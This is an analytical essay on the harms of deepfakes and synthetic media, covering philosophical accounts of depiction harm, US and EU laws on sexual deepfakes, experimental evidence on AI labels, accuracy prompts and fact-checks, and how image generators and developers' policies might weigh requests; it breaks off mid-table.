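
Regina Rini and Leah Cohen describe three harms in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022). The first is a form of objectification, in which someone fuses parts of different women into a pliable figure who can't consent to anything. In the second, which they call "illocutionary wronging", a deepfake forces its victim to say things she would rather not have to say, such as a public denial that she appeared in a sex video. The third is "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone alters so many recordings of a person's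 life that she loses confidence in her own memory.

Of objectification, forced denials and gaslighting, only objectification is clearly independent of belief. A woman has to issue denials because others might otherwise believe the video, and gaslighting works by deceiving the victim herself. But something close to a forced denial can happen even when everyone knows the image is fake. Siracusano still had to talk to the press about a picture of herself in her underwear, although she had no false story to correct.

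Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins consider images that their makers do not intend to be accurate. In *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023), they argue that distributing such an image without the depicted person's consent violates her right that others not tamper with her social identity. This right rests on her interest in having some say over how she relates to other people. Suppose a woman's colleagues have all watched a sex video of her that is labelled as synthetic. They know she had no part in it, but they may find it hard to sit through a meeting with her as they did before, and she had no say in that change.

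Deepfakes are especially worrying on this view because they have what Story and Jenkins call "phenomenal immediacy". Representations that are harder to doubt have more of it, so a written story about the same woman would be easier to dismiss. Whether a known fake changes how people see someone is partly an empirical question. The experiments with Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma suggest that it can, but most of that damage faded within a week. The experiments used political speeches, and people may find a sexual image harder to put out of mind.

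The accounts agree more about a labelled image than about one that its maker never shows to anybody:

| Account of the wrong | Published with a clear label | Never shown to anybody |
|---|---|---|
| Control over one's likeness (de Ruiter) | Wrong if the person would object | Probably still wrong |
| Objectification (Rini and Cohen) | Wrong | Probably still wrong |
| Forced denials and gaslighting (Rini and Cohen) | Mostly absent | Absent |
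| Tampering with social identity (Story and Jenkins) | Wrong | Worrying, but perhaps not wrong in itself |

The hidden image is a difficult case because it resembles a private sexual fantasy, and few people think such a fantasy wrongs anyone. Carl Öhman called this the "pervert's dilemma" in a 2020 paper. Anyone who condemns the image but not the fantasy has to explain how they differ. Öhman answers that deepfake pornography as a practice is connected to inequality between men and women.

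A simpler difference is that other people can find a file. If the chance of a leak is 1% a year, an image kept for ten years has almost a 10% chance of getting out. The woman might also find it herself, which could frighten and humiliate her even though she knows it is fake and only she and its maker have seen it. It is therefore reasonable to say that making the image puts her at risk, whether or not it also wrongs her. However, it is hard to identify any harm until someone finds the image.

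### Pictures of a group

An image can also degrade people without showing any particular person. EDMO describes how Germany's AfD used AI pictures that contrasted blond, blue-eyed Germans with dark-skinned migrants supposedly profiting from the state. Those pictures suggest a factual claim, which may be false. A cartoon that draws members of a minority as rats can degrade them without suggesting any factual claim, because nobody thinks they are rats.

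The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives one reason to think such a cartoon harms them anyway. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he argues that people need to be able to take for granted that others accept them as members of society in good standing. Hateful posters in the street take that assurance away. A woman who passes one with her children may start to avoid that street, or wonder which of her neighbours put it up.

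This can happen without her believing anything false. If the poster leads her to think that some people nearby despise her and want others to join them, she may well be right. This case is a better counterexample to the looser version of the deception view than most of the experiments, because the harm comes from a true belief.

One objection is that the hatred does the harm and the cartoon only reveals that hatred. If so, removing the cartoon would leave her in the same danger but less aware of it. The objection is serious when the image only gives her information. But a poster outside her home also insults her and invites others to do the same, just as shouting a slur at her does more than tell her the speaker's opinion.

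A second reply is that false beliefs probably do cause much of the damage. Someone who sees minorities drawn as vermin every day may come to think of them as dirty or dangerous, which is a false belief about real people even if nobody presented the drawings as factual records. Seeing many such images may also lead members of the minority to fear more people than they need to.

The third argument is that synthetic images add little harm, because hateful cartoons existed long before AI and one more changes little on a forum already full of them. This is convincing for images that only committed racists see, such as most of the images on 4chan. It is much weaker for images that reach the people they target, for instance in a town's Facebook group or a school chat.

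Openly artificial images can harm members of a group even when nobody believes they are real, but the harm seems to depend heavily on whether those members see them. An "AI-generated" label wouldn't help, because viewers already know the images are artificial.

### Realism as a legal test

The United States and the European Union now have laws against sexual deepfakes that apply even when nobody is deceived, though whether they apply still depends on how realistic the image is.

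The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", an intimate image of an identifiable person that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". If the person depicted is an adult, the prosecution must show that they did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that what it shows is not a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm. Psychological harm is enough, so the person's distress can count even if no viewer was fooled.

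The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery to intimidate or extort is also a crime, but making the forgery is not. Platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether labels matter. A court could compare the picture itself with a photograph, and then a caption reading "AI-generated" would make no difference. Or it could decide that an image "viewed as a whole" includes a large watermark across the middle, which no reasonable person would expect on an authentic photograph. Under the second reading, a publisher could avoid liability by disclosing that the image is fake, even though the victim would be humiliated just as much. The first reading fits better with an Act that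 counts psychological harm.

The European Union regulates the AI systems instead. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits supplying or using a system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers systems built for this purpose, often called "nudification" apps. It also covers general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, if the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place.

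The ban does not require that an image be published or that it deceive anyone. The regulation's preamble calls the images a form of sexual violence and lists dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life among the interests they damage. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the law, described the apps' purpose as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, in a statement quoted in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

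"Realistic" here means that the person's face, voice or body appears credible and lifelike. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's own. A label should therefore not affect whether the ban applies, although the EU's separate disclosure duties may still require one. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

| Image made without consent | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU ban |
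|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude, published with a label | Covered, unless the label makes it distinguishable from a real photograph | Covered |
| Realistic nude, never shown to anybody | Not covered | The provider may be liable, but a private user is probably exempt |
| Cartoonish nude | Not covered | Not covered |
| Realistic picture in underwear | Not covered | Not covered |
| Minority drawn as vermin | Not covered | Not covered |

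The AI Act probably exempts the private user, because it does not impose its obligations on people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity", a clause that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. Someone who makes an image at home and keeps it hidden may therefore break no EU rule, although the company that sold the app does. National criminal law may still apply to the user. This is a sensible way to treat a risk, since the company may have thousands of customers and some of their images will leak.

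Both laws require realism, which may seem odd if deception isn't the problem. One justification is that the requirement protects free expression. The EU regulation's preamble cites it as a reason the ban is a proportionate restriction on speech, and it keeps most caricature out of the American Act. Another is that realistic images may be worse for the victim, as Story and Jenkins's idea of immediacy suggests. But a crude cartoon of a schoolgirl, passed around her class, could humiliate her badly, and neither law's provision on adults or general nudity would cover it, though laws on child sexual abuse material might.

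The picture of Siracusano would probably fall outside the EU ban even if Vannacci had posted it after 2 December, because the ban exempts partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts and the picture showed her in underwear. The absurdity of the cake would not affect whether the ban applied. Italy's own law against harmful deepfakes fits the case awkwardly for a different reason. It punishes those who cause someone "unjust harm" by spreading AI-altered images without consent, but only if the images could mislead people about whether they are genuine. Her lawyers would have to argue that a picture of three people sharing a cake called Calabria could have misled someone, although her complaint was not about deception.

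## What labels, fact-checks and accuracy reminders can do

Matilde Siracusano's complaint was about what someone had done with her picture, and a label would not have addressed it. Most defences that platforms and governments use are accuracy-based, meaning they help people notice whether content is true or authentic. An accuracy reminder prompts people to think about whether content is true before they share it, but gives no information about a particular post. A fact-check or warning gives them a reason to be less confident in a claim. An AI label shows how a picture was made, and people have to work out for themselves what that implies.

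### "Made by AI" and "false"

A correct AI label does not show whether a piece of media is misleading. A charity might illustrate an accurate report on a famine with an AI image to avoid showing a real child. Someone else might post genuine footage of one war and say it shows another. The label would appear only on the charity's image, so a viewer who relied on it to judge what was false would misjudge both.

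Provenance marks, which record where a file came from, have the same limitation. C2PA credentials, named after the industry coalition behind the standard, are signed records that are attached to a file and can state what tool made it. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark in the image itself. LeeYouk (2026) notes in *Unspectacular Feed* that credentials help people verify a file's origin but do not establish that its content is accurate. The war footage could carry a valid credential. A screenshot can also separate a picture from its credential.

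Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested whether people take "AI-generated" to mean "false". In their first experiment, almost 2,000 Americans saw 16 illustrated headlines, half of them true, and rated either their accuracy or their own willingness to share them. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while labelling false headlines as false lowered them by 9.33 points. People evidently don't treat the two labels as equivalent, but the AI label also made them more sceptical of true headlines.

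A second experiment explained the label to some participants. The label made people sceptical if they got no explanation or read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not if they read that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. People seem to assume the most extensive use of AI unless they are told otherwise. The same could happen with pictures, where "AI-generated" might refer to an invented flood or a slightly extended background. A magazine creator interviewed by LeeYouk had not disclosed small edits like the extended background, and worried that a label would make viewers assume the whole post was artificial.

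### Accuracy reminders

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. Before deciding what they would share, some participants saw a reminder, such as a request to rate the accuracy of one neutral headline or a 30-second video about thinking before sharing. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without a reminder and 0.309 with one, a fall of about 10%. Willingness to share true headlines barely changed (0.396 against 0.404).

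The analysis included every relevant experiment the group completed between 2017 and 2020, published or not, so selective publication can't explain the result. But the experiments measured what people said they would share, shortly after a reminder. They don't show that reminders change belief, and a reminder gives people no reason to believe or doubt a particular headline.

Researchers have disagreed about whether accuracy reminders work on Republicans. In *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing*, Fleischman (2024) recounts that a group led by the psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in 2022 that reminders had "little to no effect" on Republicans. The two sides then analysed the same data together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* reports 70 analyses of 21 experiments, with 27,828 participants. Reminders improved the quality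 of what Republicans and conservatives shared in all 70 analyses, but the effect was significantly smaller for them than for Democrats in half. Fleischman reports that most of the analyses van der Linden's side had named in advance as most central showed this difference, but the two sides did not agree on whether it is genuine.

Across the analyses, reminders reduced the sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. So reminders work on Republicans, though probably somewhat less well than on Democrats. This could be because the Republicans in these experiments had stronger reasons to share headlines whether or not they were true, or because they found more of the false headlines believable. In the second case, a reminder wouldn't stop someone who thinks about a false headline and concludes that it is true.

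*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes an experiment that researchers at Meta ran on 33 million Facebook users. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 adverts reminding them to think about accuracy, in place of ordinary adverts. Among users who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment, the first advert reduced the probability of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. There was no detectable effect over the full three weeks.

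The 2.6% is a relative reduction. The estimated absolute fall was 0.057 percentage points, which implies that about 2.2% of these users would otherwise have shared misinformation in that hour. The whole group made up 6.5% of the sample, or a little over two million people. If all of them had received the advert, about 1,200 fewer people would have shared misinformation during the hour.

In a second experiment, with 75,763 Twitter users, the treatment group saw almost three reminders a day for at least eight days. Among active users who had recently shared misinformation, the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. "Low-quality" described the linked website, so some of the stories may have been true. Repetition seems to help, which makes sense if people soon stop thinking about accuracy. The effects are small, but the reminders were adverts, which are easy to scroll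 past. A reminder built into the share button might work better.

### Fact-checks and Community Notes

Fact-checks give people information that reminders don't. According to *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, earlier research shows that debunking usually reduces false belief and that fact-checkers' warnings substantially reduce willingness to share. The paper also says that later studies have not confirmed early fears that corrections backfire.

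Some research finds that corrections and warnings fail or have limited effects. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend a meta-analysis in which debunking false claims about science failed on average. L. H. Butler and colleagues dispute that result. On politics, Duke's *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks* summarises research she co-wrote, which found that corrections usually work but not enough to overcome party loyalty. Sometimes they strengthened people's belief in the false claim, particularly when the fact-checker belonged to the other side. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings about fake news helped only briefly before partisan bias returned.

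Most false claims also never get a fact-check, and those that do often get one too late. X tries to fix this with Community Notes, which leave the corrections to users. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a study of five years of posts with such notes, found that 11% of the notes mentioned AI generation, while only 1% of the posts' captions mentioned AI. The notes therefore often told readers something the poster had left out.

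Partisans might use the system to attack their opponents. *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, by Martel, Allen and colleagues, examined this risk using a survey of 2,380 Americans and data from Community Notes. More politically motivated people did target the other side more, but they also contributed more and were at least as good as others at flagging false posts rather than true ones. Partisan volunteers may therefore choose their targets unfairly but still be right about most of them.

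This doesn't guarantee a fair result overall. If one side has far more active volunteers, the other side's falsehoods will get most of the corrections, even if every correction is accurate.

People may also accept notes more readily than experts' verdicts. Many Americans doubt professional fact-checkers' independence, and *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* finds that notes increase trust. But people who trust a note may still not act on it, as Amy Kremer's refusal to take down the Hurricane Helene picture suggests.

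### AI labels: belief and sharing

The most informative study of AI labels on images is Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw a real social media post with a misleading AI image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. They first said how likely they would be to share the post. Then, after an unrelated task, they rated their belief in its main claim. These are the changes compared with an unlabelled post, in standard deviations:

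| Label | Belief in the claim | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, all labels together | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Experiment 1, "AI-Generated" | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Experiment 2, all labels together | −0.25 | −0.11 |

In the first experiment, the "AI-Generated" label made people less inclined to believe the claim but had no detectable effect on their willingness to share it. In the second, a label stating only that AI had made the image also had no clear effect on sharing (−0.07). Participants answered the sharing question immediately after seeing the label, so they had no time to forget it. The other three labels in the first experiment ("Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False") did reduce willingness to share, so it was not already too low to fall.

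One explanation is that people would be embarrassed to share a post labeled "Manipulated" or "False" because those words imply wrongdoing, whereas "AI-Generated" describes a technique that many people use innocently. But the "Manipulated" label also reduced belief by about twice as much as the AI label (0.27 against 0.14), so its effect on sharing could have come from belief alone. The AI label could also have reduced sharing modestly, since its plausible effects on sharing range from −0.15 to 0.08.

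More specific warnings may help. Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026), in *Combating deepfakes*, showed 317 social media users in China deepfake videos with different warnings. Concretely worded warnings reduced engagement and made people keener to verify the video. Making the label red increased the wish to verify only when the wording was concrete. The experiment was small and measured intentions, but it suggests platforms should avoid vague labels such as "AI info".

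A label can also change how accurate something seems without changing what people support. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a nationally representative sample of British adults read text about a policy. Labelling the text as AI-generated made it seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for the policy. The label may still have worked as it should, since AI authorship of the description doesn't make the policy itself any worse.

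### Missing and misleading labels

Labels can help only if they appear. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, using search terms such as "flood" and "war" along with terms about AI, and examined 500 by hand. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts the researchers identified as deepfakes. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

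The researchers also uploaded 17 new files from ten popular AI tools. Although 15 of them contained detectable provenance signals, the platforms labelled only 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X only 7 of 17. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read. Someone who saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another may therefore remove its credential without meaning to.

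Unlabelled fakes might even benefit from the labels on others. Research on fact-checking has found that when some false stories carry warnings, people become more inclined to believe the false stories that don't. Suppose that a third of deepfakes carry a label, that each label reduces belief by *x*, and that the labels raise belief in each unlabelled deepfake by *y*. If all the deepfakes reach equally many people, labelling reduces total belief only if

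*x* / 3 > 2*y* / 3

that is, only if *y* is less than half of *x*. It may well be much less, but the risk shrinks quickly as coverage improves. With 80% coverage, *y* could be almost four times *x* before the labels did more harm than good.

AI labels may also make false stories with real pictures more convincing. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images but did not protect people from all of them. People used the labels, which only show how an image was made, to judge whether the claim was true. LeeYouk notes that participants also became more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones.

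General warnings have a similar drawback. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis (2023) told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, while the rest selected at least one genuine video. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, based on experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, also found that fact-checks and media literacy tips could make people more suspicious of true information. Politicians can exploit this suspicion by dismissing real footage of themselves as AI-generated.

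### When lower credence doesn't stop a share

The sharing inequality shows why a label can affect belief and sharing so differently. A person shares an item when *a* · *p* + *s* > *c* · (1 − *p*) + *k*. Take someone who thinks a picture has a one in five chance of being real (*p* = 0.2) and gets a value of 2 from sharing it whether or not it is real (*s* = 2). With the illustrative numbers used earlier (*a* = 1, *c* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.5), they will share it, because 2.2 is greater than 1.7.

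Now suppose a label reduces this person's credence to 0.05. The left-hand side falls to 2.05 and the right-hand side rises to 1.925, so the person still shares the picture. If the cost of being caught out also rises, from 1.5 to 2.5, the right-hand side becomes 2.875 and the person holds back:

| | Left-hand side | Right-hand side | Shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label (*p* = 0.2, *c* = 1.5) | 2.2 | 1.7 | Yes |
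| Label (*p* = 0.05, *c* = 1.5) | 2.05 | 1.925 | Yes |
| Label and higher cost (*p* = 0.05, *c* = 2.5) | 2.05 | 2.875 | No |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these quantities for real users. They show that a label can change a person's belief as intended without changing their decision. An accuracy reminder would not change this person's decision either, because they have already considered how likely the picture is to be real.

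The higher value of *c* would have stopped this person even without the label (2.2 against 2.5). But followers can hardly criticise someone for sharing a fake if they don't know it is fake. A label that everyone can see may therefore matter more for informing the sharer's followers than for informing the sharer. With the label, *c* needs to rise only from 1.5 to about 1.65 to prevent the share.

### Changing the cost or the reward

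Platforms can try to make sharing falsehoods less rewarding by appealing to social norms. Some of the reminders in Pennycook and Rand's experiments told participants that most other people thought it very important to share only accurate news. Reminders that did not involve rating a headline, including these, reduced false sharing by 11%. Some of the Facebook adverts used a similar message, and the effects did not differ significantly between types of advert. The experiments don't show whether these messages change what people think others will approve of or only remind them about accuracy.

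Friction, such as a confirmation screen, makes sharing take more effort. In the example with a label, raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.7 would stop the share (2.05 against 2.125). The extra step might also give an inattentive person time to think. But friction applies equally to true posts unless the platform knows which ones are false, and it is more likely to deter someone mildly interested in sharing a flood warning than a committed activist.

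In 2023, Laura Globig and her colleagues suggested a more targeted change, adding "trust" and "distrust" buttons to social media. Likes reward people for posts that please others, whether or not the posts are true. On a simulated platform, people shared more true posts relative to false ones when they could expect "trust" and "distrust" reactions.

Suppose that half of the value of 2 in the example now comes from trust reactions, which arrive only if the picture is real. Before any label, the left-hand side falls from 2.2 to 0.2 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.4, which is less than 1.7, so the person does not share. Someone with a credence of 0.9 would still share (2.8 against 0.65). Making part of the reward depend on truth therefore discourages false posts without discouraging posts that people have good reason to believe.

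Other users can only reward what they think is true or what they want to support, whether or not it is true. Partisans might press "trust" for anything that helps their side, and the buttons would then work like a second set of likes. People may also behave differently in an experiment than on a platform where they know their followers.

Platforms can also limit how many people see a post, which works whatever the sharer believes. Martel and colleagues cite evidence that showing false posts to fewer people and removing accounts that often share misinformation can reduce its spread and belief in it. Platforms already do this with synthetic media. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of the moderation decisions Instagram reported under EU rules concerned content it had tagged as synthetic, and it removed or demoted almost all of that content.

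All of these measures risk punishing people for unpopular opinions or for reporting something before they can prove it. Suppose a witness is 70% sure that a video shows police beating a protester, and gets a value of 0.5 from sharing it whether or not it does. With the original numbers, the witness shares it (1.2 against 0.95). If *c* rises to 2.5, the right-hand side becomes 1.25 and the witness doesn't share it. The same increase that stops people from knowingly sharing fakes can therefore suppress a report that is probably true.

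The penalty also depends on whether others call a post false, and they may be wrong. A platform could reduce this risk by penalising only clear fabrications and offering an appeal, but it would then miss a lot of damaging material. Martel and colleagues cite research finding that misleading Facebook posts about vaccines contributed greatly to vaccine hesitancy, although fact-checkers had not flagged them because they were not outright false. No rule would catch all such posts without also penalising sincere doubts.

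Labelling can also hurt honest creators. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was mandatory. If creators lose trust and followers by labelling their work, but lose nothing by hiding their use of AI unless somebody notices, they have a reason to hide it.

### The EU's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. It also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to visibly label any deepfake they make as artificial. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith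 notes that deepfakes made before 2 August don't need labels.

The duty to disclose applies only to deepfakes in the Act's sense, meaning content that resembles something that exists or plausibly could exist, and that might mislead part of the foreseeable audience. Under the European Commission's guidelines, photorealism makes an image more likely to count as a deepfake but isn't decisive. For example, special effects in the background of a film usually don't count because audiences expect them, but an AI-generated actor probably does.

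A deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system, can't rely on an invisible watermark to meet the duty to disclose, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. A watermark like the one in the Russian embassy's picture of Putin would not be enough.

If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, its maker has a lighter duty and can disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil the work. One example in the guidelines is a manipulated image that humorously criticises a politician's decisions. The satire must be obvious to the audience, and the ordinary duty applies if a work is both informative and creative.

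Rijsbosch and colleagues think the Act's personal-use exemption from labelling could cover a large share of social media users. If the Lancaster bridge picture had been made as a private joke in an EU country, its maker might have had no duty to label it. Deployers also don't have to plan for reposts beyond the audience they can reasonably foresee, although unlabelled copies can cause much of the deception.

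Cheap fakes fall outside Article 50 because no AI system made them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers manipulated media however it was made. It lists prominent labels among the measures very large platforms can use to reduce serious risks, but doesn't strictly require them. Genuine footage with a false caption seems to fall outside both provisions, since nobody has generated or manipulated it.

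Even a perfectly observed duty would address the four routes to harm unevenly:

| Route | What a visible disclosure can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Lower credence that the event happened | False claims attached to real footage, and viewers who miss the label |
| Influence without belief | Reduce the part that depends on doubt about whether the media is fake | Feelings and associations that survive a believed warning |
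| Pretext | Weaken the excuse for people who want a true reason | Audiences that accept an excuse they doubt |
| Depiction harm | Prevent damage from viewers who would otherwise be fooled | Humiliation, intimidation and insult |

The experiments with confession videos and fake witnesses suggest that fakes still have some influence on viewers who have been warned, though part of that influence may come from viewers who were still unsure what was real. For sexual images of real people, the EU relies mainly on banning the systems that make them.

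### The case for accuracy-based defences

Defenders of these measures can point out that most people don't want to spread falsehoods. Pennycook and Rand note that an overwhelming majority say it is important to share only accurate news. Accuracy reminders would have no effect if nobody meant this, though some people may say it only because it sounds good. In *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, Setionago (2026) reports on four large experiments in which people found true messages more persuasive than false ones and were more likely to share them.

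If 10% to 25% of decisions to share false political headlines are made knowingly, the other 75% to 90% are made by people who are mistaken or not thinking about accuracy. Fact-checks and reminders can help these people. The measures would be worthwhile even if they had no effect on people who share knowingly, as long as they were inexpensive and didn't make people doubt true information. Their small effects in field tests are a better reason for disappointment than the fact that some people knowingly share false headlines.

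Helping people who would otherwise believe a fake can also affect those who wouldn't. A commentator may post a picture they know is fake to get angry replies and thousands of reposts. If labels lead many followers to scroll past, the commentator's *s* falls, even though the commentator learned nothing new from them.

Debunking a rumour may weaken it as a pretext in the same way. In the experiments in India and Pakistan, telling people that a rumour was baseless reduced their support for the mob that had acted on it. If the people planning to attack the imaginary asylum hotel need neighbours to look away, and the neighbours will do so only if they believe that the nurse was beaten, a prompt correction could remove that protection.

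A public label could also disrupt coordination among the attackers. Suppose each of them privately doubts the picture but thinks the others believe it. Telling each one privately that it is fake would change little, because they would still expect the others to turn up. If the label is on the post itself, each can infer that the others have probably seen it too, and that some may now stay at home. This would not work on a group that had openly agreed to use the fake as a signal, and nobody seems to have tested it on a real crowd.

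## How an AI system should weigh a request for synthetic media

People can label or fact-check a picture only after it has been made. The company that runs an image generator can act earlier, by refusing a request, changing what the picture shows or adding a watermark. But it must then estimate the picture's potential harm before anyone has seen it. Fact-checkers already have a method for estimating the harm of false claims, under which most harm requires someone to believe the claim.

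### A method that starts from belief

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, explains how fact-checkers can choose which claims to check when they can't check them all. He developed the method at the University of Westminster by comparing 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, looking for differences between those that had done damage and similar ones that had not. A fact-checker asks three questions in order:

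1. Would the claim give people who believed it a substantially false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people think the claim is true, or likely enough to be true, to cause a specific harm by acting on it?
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act, either now or after hearing similar claims many times?

Harm here means an injury that others can verify, such as illness, violence or financial loss. A false belief doesn't count in itself, and neither does brief fear or anger. Earlier research must also show that similar claims have caused the same kind of harm. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. One man with a rifle carried out the attack on the Washington pizzeria, but a boycott needs thousands of people to hurt a large company.

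Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied these questions to 112 items of confirmed or suspected AI content that Full Fact had covered between January 2025 and March 2026. They found that 46 had the potential to cause a specific harm and 66 had little or none:

| Rating | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for a specific harm | 46 | A "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital |
| Little or none, because the item was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president, in US custody |
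| Little or none, because acting on it would not matter | 19 | A sports car that survived the Los Angeles wildfires |
| Little or none, because too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping human waste at sea |
| Little or none, because believers lacked the means or motive to act | 6 | Hurricane Melissa from above, seen mostly by people far from the storm |

The ratings are forecasts. They mean that the conditions for a harm were in place, not that the harm happened. Cunliffe-Jones still wants independent researchers to compare such forecasts with outcomes. The sample also isn't typical of AI content, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking.

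View counts were a poor guide to the ratings. More than half of the items with at least a million views had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of the MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

### Ratings that might change

The belief test lowered at most 24 of the ratings. If all 24 items had passed both that test and the question about means and motive, 70 of the 112 items would count as potentially harmful instead of 46. These 24 are a good place to look for pretexts, because each had already passed a check on whether acting on it would matter.

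Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe only one of the 24, the video of the cruise ship. It had more than 1.8 million views, but the replies were overwhelmingly sceptical, and thousands of people would have to believe the video for it to hurt a cruise company. Counting pretext and depiction harm would probably not change this rating. People who already opposed cruise ships could cite the video, but they could just as easily cite real pollution, and the video doesn't target any person or minority.

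An item would deserve a higher rating if it showed a recognisable person or minority and people used it against them while admitting it was fake. A researcher could look for this in the replies to the other 23. A comment such as "obviously AI, but this is exactly what they do" suggests that the commenter accepts the message while knowing the picture is fake, but a comment that gives a time and place to meet is more worrying.

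Accounting for depiction harm would probably change few ratings in this sample, because the sample contained no fake sexual content and only one item about a private individual. It might matter more among the 17 narrowly inaccurate items. The picture of Maduro is one of these because US forces really had detained him. By the same reasoning, a fact-checker might give a low rating to the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, since officers had arrested her. The invented tears demeaned her, even though they hardly change anyone's understanding of the arrest.

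The method allows for some harm without belief. Cunliffe-Jones gives three examples from his 250 claims: a falsehood can damage the mental health of someone already traumatised, clickbait can spread a computer virus, and a bureaucracy can adopt a false number that nobody believes. Two of the 46 higher-rated items come close to the other routes to harm. One was a set of fake pictures of "British vigilantes" slashing migrants' boats, which the team thought could justify similar attacks.

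The other showed a man resembling Arsen Ostrovsky, who was injured in the December 2025 mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia, smiling while a woman applied fake blood to his face. The replies included threats and antisemitic abuse. Some of the people who replied may have believed he had staged his injuries, and others may have wanted a reason to abuse him.

Cunliffe-Jones has good reasons to require belief in most other cases. A fact-check works mainly by changing what people believe, so a day spent checking a video that everyone already doubts is mostly wasted. The threshold is also low enough to cover the unconvinced rail staff in Lancaster, because people need only think the claim likely enough to act on. And the replies to a video give some evidence of belief, although commenters may not be typical of viewers.

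A condition like this is also needed to prevent overreach, because almost any falsehood could contribute to some harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues want policy to separate harmful content from content that has no real consequences. The evidence on riots and on support for mobs in India and Pakistan also suggests that the most harmful pretexts usually depend on people believing them.

So the belief condition seems right for fact-checkers, but an AI system has no replies to read when a request arrives. It can also prevent more kinds of harm, such as humiliation that no fact-check would undo, by refusing to make a picture or making it less cruel. The system should therefore count belief as one source of harm among several.

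### What developers' rules depend on

Some of the large developers' written rules already cover harms that don't depend on anyone believing the media. The main documents are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, the name under which xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules. The current OpenAI policy took effect on 20 November 2026, and the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's to 12 November. Google's separate *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover what that app should produce.

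A rule can depend on whether content could deceive someone, whether the person shown consented, whom the content targets, or what the user is likely to do with it. The words in brackets below give the basis of each rule:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political images | Bans campaign messages at scale (likely use) and deceptive synthetic media (deception) | Bans undisclosed synthetic media that seems to come from a candidate or official (deception) | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive (deception) | No specific rule, but bans fabricated endorsements and evidence (deception) |
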